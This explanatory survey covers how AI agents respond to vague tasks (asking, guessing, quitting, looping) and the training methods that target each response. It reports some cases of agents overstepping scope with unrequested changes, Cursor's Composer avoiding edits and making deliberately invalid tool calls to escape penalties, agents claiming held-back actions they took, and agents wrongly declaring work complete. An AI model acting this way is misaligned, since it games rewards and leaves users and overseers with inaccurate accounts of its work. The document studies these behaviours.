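According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 can widen a task by adding steps nobody requested or by applying its own judgement about what the task should be. Given the sales request, such an agent might clean the file, email it, and then redesign the spreadsheet. Anthropic's suggested prompt tells the model to make routine decisions itself and to check with the user only if different readings of the request would lead to materially different work. The guide also recommends stating the scope explicitly for narrow tasks. Some testers complained instead that the model did less than they had asked. The guide doesn't link the widening to vague requests in particular.

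Claude Fable 5.1 can stop too early or do more than the task requires. On long unsupervised tasks, it sometimes announces its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for something the user has already requested, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*. When it builds an open-ended feature, it may also fix nearby code, add behavior the task didn't mention, or save more test files than the change needs. Anthropic reports that an explicit instruction substantially reduces this extra work with no measurable change in task success, but gives no numbers.

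The prompt against early stopping begins by telling the model that it is working autonomously, and that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. Anthropic says this opening produces much of the effect, which supports the idea that some early stops are habits carried over from chat. The same prompt can make Fable 5.1 less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, so a developer who uses it to prevent early stops may get more wrong guesses.

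A model sometimes takes a request more literally than the user meant it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that a user who asks Claude to "suggest some changes" may get only suggestions, even if they wanted the changes made. The guide includes one prompt that makes the model act by default and another that makes it wait for clear instructions. No single default suits every user, because the same words can be a request for advice or for action.

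Stopping and scope remain concerns in the latest Claude models. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 covers finishing long tasks, approvals and "caution that builds up". Anthropic also lists initiative and scope as topics for Sonnet 5.5, and early stopping in long agent prompts for Haiku 5.5.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says the model can take on problems that were too ambiguous for earlier models, but gives no measurements. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* recommends asking the model for a "blind spot pass" before the work begins, to find things the user doesn't know to ask about.

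### Whether models mostly ask, guess, quit or loop

The closest thing to a count of these outcomes comes from the tasks that agents should have declined in the study by Liu and colleagues:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Declined or asked | 59.9% |
| Did the task anyway, without objecting | 19.7% |
| Neither did the task nor explained why | 17.8% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

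Declining or asking was the most common outcome. When agents failed, they did the task anyway about as often as they stopped without explaining why. Stopping without explanation resembles silent quitting and happened in 38 percent of Kimi K2.5's runs, but the measure doesn't distinguish quitting from getting stuck. The shares also cover all eight scenarios, including broken tools and conflicting evidence, so they may differ for vague requests alone.

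LHAW suggests that whether agents ask or guess depends on the kind of task. Agents asked in at least half of the MCP-Atlas runs, but most seldom asked about bugs. There, they could search the code and had to guess whatever it didn't contain.

Looping is probably less common than guessing in large models, but the evidence is indirect. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, only 4 to 10 percent of runs reached the time limit, whichever detail was vague or missing. That figure would not include loops that ended before the limit. How often large models do too much is even harder to judge, because the reports come from Anthropic's guides, which give no rates.

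No published figures show how often the models of late 2026 reach each of these outcomes on vague tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra tends to propose a step and wait, which suggests that asking for confirmation has become more common in at least one of them. OpenAI's remedy is to tell the model to make an assumption and continue, so the same model may ask in one product and guess in another.

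## How models are trained not to loop, guess or quit

Unlike a prompt, which changes how a model behaves in one product, training changes the model itself. Developers mainly train models by giving them examples to imitate or by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the results. Experiments on loops mostly used small models and fully specified problems. Experiments on asking for clarification also mostly used small models, but with requests that lacked details, and their main results don't count loops. These experiments therefore leave open whether a model that learns to ask also loops less.

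### Lowering the probability of repeated words

A language model normally learns from text by minimising −log p(x | h), where x is the next token and h is the text before it. In 2020, Sean Welleck and colleagues added a second term to this loss, in a method called unlikelihood training:

L = −log p(x | h) − α Σ log(1 − p(c | h)).

The sum runs over a set of unwanted tokens, c, and α sets the penalty's strength. When the aim is to discourage repetition, the set contains every token already in the text except the correct next one. If α is 1, an unwanted token with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30. The penalty therefore falls mainly on repeats to which the model assigns a high probability.

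Like a repetition penalty in the decoder, this probably suits ordinary prose better than mathematics. Pipis and colleagues note that repetition became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved. It returned with reasoning models, whose training examples contain a lot of backtracking and restating.

### Better reasoning to imitate

If loops come from errors in learning, as Pipis and colleagues argue, a developer could make the teacher's reasoning easier to learn. They suggest finding the places in a teacher's response that the student predicts badly and adding a short hint there, but they haven't tested this. In the earlier worked example, a hint would help the student tell the *n* situations apart.

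They tested a second idea on the star graph, in the version where the example walks try arms at random until they find the goal. They changed the examples by lowering the probability of each arm a walk had already tried by 0.1 and sharing the difference among the untried arms. After one failed attempt, the tried arm has a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four has 0.225, so learning errors of about 0.05 can no longer make the tried arm the most probable. With greedy decoding, the trained network never revisited an arm, and its accuracy rose from 44 to 100 percent.

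For a real model, the equivalent would be teacher responses that try something new after each failure. The test used a very small network and a choice it could learn almost perfectly, so it doesn't cover loops that happen because the right step is too hard to identify.

### Training on the model's own loops

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes how the company trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model that runs on a phone. Imitating reasoning examples barely changed how often the model looped. The next stage was preference training, in which a model learns to make one response more probable than another. For each prompt, the company generated six responses, and a judge model chose the best as the preferred response. The rejected response was normally the worst, but if any response looped, the company rejected that one regardless of its score. The last stage was reinforcement learning,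 which early on included a penalty for repeated sequences.

| After this stage | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which included reasoning examples | 15.74% |
| Further imitation of reasoning examples | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Most of the drop in looping came from preference training. The last part could have come from the repetition penalty or from reinforcement learning in general, because the company doesn't report a run without the penalty. Pipis and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had little effect on looping in the Phi-4 reasoning models, so the penalty is the more likely cause.

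Preference training normally compares whole responses. A later method, which the company calls Antidoom, changes the model's preferences at a single token. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* explains the steps:

1. Generate responses to hard prompts and find passages that repeat at least four times over at least 60 characters.
2. Locate the token that begins the first repeat. Common ones are "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait".
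3. Collect up to 20 other tokens that the model considered plausible at that point.
4. Train the model to prefer those alternatives there, while keeping its other probabilities close to their original values.

The loop rate fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent in an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9 to 1 percent in Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding. Benchmark scores also rose. After training, both models did best at low temperatures and worse near temperature 1. The company infers that higher temperatures had seemed helpful mainly because they prevented loops.

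Suppressing words such as "Wait" too strongly harms reasoning, so the company limits how often the most common loop-starting tokens appear in the training data. It stops training once the alternatives beat the loop-starting token in 35 percent of examples, because longer training often created new loops. A successful round can still expose other tokens that start loops, which a second round then targets.

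The alternatives in Antidoom come from the model itself, so the training doesn't teach it which step is right. The higher scores suggest that these models could often find an answer once they left the loop.

### Penalties for repetition

In reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract points for repetition. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, a 2026 study of small reasoning models, measures it by splitting a response into overlapping sequences of *n* tokens:

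repetition = 1 − (distinct sequences ÷ all sequences).

If only 400 of 1,000 sequences are distinct, the repetition score is 0.6. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) penalizes repetition only when the score is above a threshold, which allows the repetition a derivation needs.

A repetition penalty can be essential when another part of the reward concerns length. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to adapt the length of its answers to medical questions. Without the penalty, the model repeated tokens up to the 1,024-token limit, and its accuracy was 13 percent. With the penalty, it scored 56 percent and used an average of 64 tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 57 percent with 410 tokens, so the penalty mainly restored accuracy that the length reward had reduced. Qwen2.5 models didn't need the penalty.

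*MiroMind-M1* (2025) penalises repetition more heavily the earlier it begins. A 7-billion-parameter model improved more steadily on competition mathematics with this penalty than without it. The comparison tracks scores during training and does not measure looping.

These penalties target text loops. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) has the closest equivalent for action loops. It gives a model several attempts at a problem, reduces the reward with each extra attempt, and adds a penalty that grows as the share of distinct answers falls. Over five attempts, that share ranges from 1/5 if every answer is the same, which brings the largest penalty, to 1 if every answer is different.

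A developer could count distinct tool calls in the same way, but would have to exempt an agent that is waiting for a download. The agent might also learn to change an irrelevant argument each time, as Qwen2.5-0.5B did when the decoder blocked exact repeats.

### Penalties for length

Penalizing long runs might reduce both overthinking and loops. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention on underspecified questions, but the same kind of reward can encourage agents to quit.

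*Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes the training of a coding agent, explains how a length penalty can reward giving up. Suppose that success scores 1 and the penalty is proportional to the share of a 100-turn budget that an attempt uses, up to a maximum of 0.2. An agent that tries for 100 turns and fails scores −0.2, while one that quits after two turns scores −0.004. On a task that it rarely solves, the agent gets a better score by giving up. The main training run therefore has no length penalty. An unfinished attempt normally scores 0, and certain invalid ways of ending an attempt score −1.

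A length penalty can also punish the agent for a fault in the harness. In one training run described in *T1* (2026), 98.3 percent of attempts to summarise the full transcript failed because of a mismatch in length settings. The harness kept only a short fragment of the history, so agents repeated work, and the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns. A length penalty would not have restored the missing history.

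### Teaching a model to ask by example

Mistral-Interact, a 7-billion-parameter model from *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024), was an early attempt to train a model to ask clarifying questions. It talks to the user first, then hands a clearer task to a separate agent.

With GPT-4's help, the researchers wrote 1,261 training tasks, 1,012 of them vague. Human annotators listed the missing details and rated their importance. For "Locate the best yoga class in my city", the city is essential and the meaning of "best" matters less. Two copies of GPT-4 then simulated conversations between a user and an assistant. The assistant copy had the list of missing details. It first assessed what was missing, then asked one question at a time with suggested answers, and ended with a summary of what the user wanted. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on these conversations.

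Mistral-Interact correctly judged whether a task was vague in over 85 percent of cases, but a model that called every task vague would have scored 88 percent, because 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague. It also recovered over 70 percent of the most important missing details, which is a better sign of its ability. The agent that received the clarified tasks made fewer unnecessary tool calls.

Imitation doesn't always teach a model when to ask for clarification. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on example conversations containing clarifications. Neither model then asked a clarifying question on the main test, a set of questions about financial tables. Only about 16 percent of those questions are ambiguous, so a model that can't tell which ones may learn that answering is usually right, and always answer.

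### When a question is worth its cost

Rewards can make this decision explicit. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, score a conversation as

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the answer).

A question pays if it raises the expected accuracy by more than its cost, α.

Consider a constructed example in which a question costs 0.1 and a wrong guess costs 1. If *p* is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, guessing has an expected cost of *p*. Asking costs 0.1 if the reply settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

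p > 0.1.

In the sales request, if the agent considers the two files equally likely, the average penalty for guessing is 0.5, so it should ask. If it is 95 percent sure that the user means the "final" file, the average penalty is only 0.05, so it shouldn't interrupt the user with a question.

Users don't always give a useful reply. If the agent would still be wrong with probability *r* after asking, the condition becomes p − r > 0.1. With r = 0.2, the agent should ask only if its guess has more than a 30 percent chance of being wrong.

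The threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong choice is easy to undo and carries a penalty of 0.2, asking is better only when the chance of a wrong choice is above 0.1/0.2, or 50 percent. If the mistake would send the file to the wrong people and carries a penalty of 5, asking is better when that chance is above 2 percent.

The rule works only if the agent can estimate *p* reasonably well. A model that overestimates its success by 38 percentage points, as Qwen3.5-9B did on the easier terminal tasks, might put *p* at 0.05 when the true value is 0.43, and guess when it should ask. Training on outcomes could correct this because the reward depends on the actual result rather than the model's estimate.

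Berant and colleagues avoided rewarding lucky guesses. For each request, they tried many conversations under every interpretation, found the sequence of actions with the best average reward, and trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence. If a request has two equally likely readings, a guess gets a perfect reward in half of the conversations but a mediocre one on average.

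The main model, Gemma 2 9B, learned to ask when the penalty for questions was low, to answer several interpretations of the request when the penalty for words was low, and to guess when both penalties were high. It also adapted to penalties that hadn't appeared in training. Stating the penalties in the prompt didn't have this effect on a model without this training.

### Comparing outcomes with and without a question

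A question followed by success may have contributed nothing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, address this by running the same agent from the same point in a task, sometimes with a particular question and sometimes without it. The value of the question is

g = Q − V,

where Q is the average score when the agent asks and V is the average when it proceeds as it normally would. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose, so g is about zero. Asking when the user has to arrive can decide the matter.

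The researchers use these comparisons to train both the agent and a small controller that predicts which questions are worth asking. They repeat the comparisons during training because the agent gains more from a question as it gets better at using answers, and less as it gets better at working alone. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Without training | Rewarding task success only | CLEAT |
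|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning with unstated preferences | 26.7% | 42.3% | 63.7% |
| Judging whether a request is vague | 65.7% | 66.1% | 84.0% |
| Answering questions with missing information | 38.7% | 39.7% | 48.4% |

Rewarding task success alone helped with travel planning but barely improved the model's judgement of whether a task was vague. The vagueness test uses the tasks written for Mistral-Interact. If the share of vague tasks is the same, a model that always asked would again score 88 percent, higher than CLEAT. The travel result is stronger evidence, and most of the gain remained (59.5 percent) when the researchers removed the controller.

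CLEAT also beat training on task success alone in models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Even so, Qwen3-4B resolved every missing point in only 35 percent of the questions with missing information. The method needs many restarts from the same point with the same user goal, which is easy with a simulated user but hardly possible with a real one.

### Rewarding the decision to ask

Li and colleagues used data that labels each question as ambiguous or clear, and added a bonus or penalty at the end of the conversation:

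| | Ambiguous question | Clear question |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model answered directly | −0.3 | 0 |

A second reward measures how much the user's reply helped. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is 0.3 times the difference in log-probability. For example, if a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33.

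On the financial questions, the 7-billion-parameter model went from never asking for clarification to asking for it on 87 percent of ambiguous questions. Its answer score rose from 0.58 to 0.80 out of 1. The 3-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 54 percent, and its score rose from 0.54 to 0.67.

The side effect is needless questions. The larger model also asked for clarification on 26 percent of the clear questions, and the smaller model on 18 percent. If 16 of every 100 test questions are ambiguous, the larger model asks for clarification on 14 of those and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its requests are unnecessary.

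### Training coding agents to ask

For a coding agent, testing every question by its outcome is expensive because each test requires a full attempt at the task. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, instead trained Qwen3-8B to write questions about incomplete bug reports and rewarded four properties of the questions:

- The report doesn't already contain the answer.
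- The questions are specific to this bug and differ from one another.
- The user could plausibly answer them.
- They ask for the kinds of information that had the strongest link to success in earlier tests, above all error messages.

The checks run in order, and a set of questions that fails one gets no credit for the later ones. Otherwise, the model could earn points by asking for facts already in the report, which any user can supply.

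A separate 36-billion-parameter agent then tried to fix 250 bugs with the answers. A simulated user supplied them from the complete report.

| Who wrote the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, full training | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent saw the complete report | 41.6% | – |

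The trained model made up three-quarters of the drop in success caused by the missing information. It led GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two did about equally well, but it asked 41 percent fewer questions. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 percent, barely above the rate with no questions at all. Even with full training, only 37 percent of the questions were answerable from the complete report, and the model still missed gaps that it could have found only through a deep understanding of the code.

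*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trains the agent itself to ask for help while it works. It scores the agent's questions by the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that are well aimed) and recall (the share of real gaps that the agent asks about). An agent that asks about everything might have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, for a score of only 0.4. Because this score comes too rarely to guide training, the agent also gets a reward for each question. Precision, recall and task success all improved. An agent trained only on database tasks got better at asking about software tasks, and vice versa.

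Timing is harder to reward. If each question carries a fixed penalty, an agent loses no more reward for asking late than for asking early, unless the delay harms the result. Gulati and colleagues measured the share of actions before a clarification that don't appear in runs with complete instructions. This share grew the later the clarification arrived. A developer could also penalize these extra actions, though some may be useful exploration.

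Rewards for asking can also teach an agent to avoid work. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its model Composer partly on how users respond to its edits. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited code, but Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

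### Training for persistence

Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if its work passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Stopping early earns 0, so continuing is better whenever it has any chance of success. This reward discourages quitting, but it also encourages guessing. If a detail is missing and a guess has a 5 percent chance of passing, guessing earns 0.05 on average, while saying that the task can't go ahead earns 0.

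A penalty for wrong results changes this. If a wrong result costs *w* and an honest stop earns 0, a guess that succeeds with probability *q* pays only when

q > w / (1 + w).

With *w* = 1, a guess is worth making only if it has a better than even chance of being right. But if *w* is too high, the agent may give up on hard tasks that it could have solved.

The best evidence that such rewards encourage guessing is Tong and colleagues' experiment with single questions, where training only on answerable problems made models worse at handling missing premises. An unmeasured but possible effect is that a reward based on tests also encourages an agent to do more than the task requires, because extra changes don't lower the reward as long as every test still passes.

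Agents can also learn to quit in ways that avoid a bad score. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor's model, Composer, learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then went unpenalized. Cursor now treats the invalid calls as negative examples.

The most direct evidence on persistence in a small model comes from training by imitation rather than by rewards. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a larger model's completed terminal tasks, varying only how much of each run they kept. They then gave each trained model eight attempts at every test task.

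| Tokens kept from each run | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes after recovering from an error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 61 | 10 hours |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 72 | 22 hours |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 82 | 35 hours |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 83 | 51 hours |

Dang and colleagues conclude that short training examples make an agent stop too early and very long ones make it persist too long. The agent may stop early because a short cutoff removes the endings of long runs, so the model sees only early endings.

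The table only partly supports the paper's conclusion. Recoveries increased, but no faster than successes overall, since they made up 78 percent of successes at the shortest cutoff and 75 percent at the longest. Between the last two cutoffs, successful runs lengthened from 10.8 to 12.7 steps without becoming more common, which suggests excessive persistence.

Choosing the examples helped more than lengthening them. The researchers first trained the model on short openings, then on only the later parts of the long runs to which it already assigned the highest probability. Successful attempts at the longest cutoff rose from 110 to 126. With half the long examples, the model still reached 122, and training took 23 percent less time. All the tasks had complete instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more persistent agent guesses more often when instructions are incomplete.

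Frontier agents still stop early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* found that 77 percent of runs on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, ended before the limit. On AutoLab, agents closed 87 percent of the runs they ended themselves by claiming the work was complete, and mentioned the time in only 3 percent. Rewarding an agent for finishing may do little if it wrongly judges its work complete.

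### What developers state and what outsiders infer

Liquid AI and Cursor describe specific rewards or training data and the behavior that followed. These accounts are better evidence of what caused the behavior than a description of the finished model would be, although neither company published a full set of comparisons.

Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI tell customers is about behavior and prompts. Anthropic's counts of reversed answers show that it monitored indecision while training Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not which change in training reduced it. Google researchers developed the method that penalizes each question and tested it on the open Gemma 2 models, but that doesn't show that Google trains Gemini this way.

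Opus 5's tendency to widen tasks could come from a reward for completing long work, from the examples the model imitated, or from a judge that scored thorough answers higher, so it is conjecture that Anthropic used such a reward. Composer, for example, asked frequent questions because unwritten code carried no penalty, but someone who saw only the questions might have concluded that Cursor rewarded asking.
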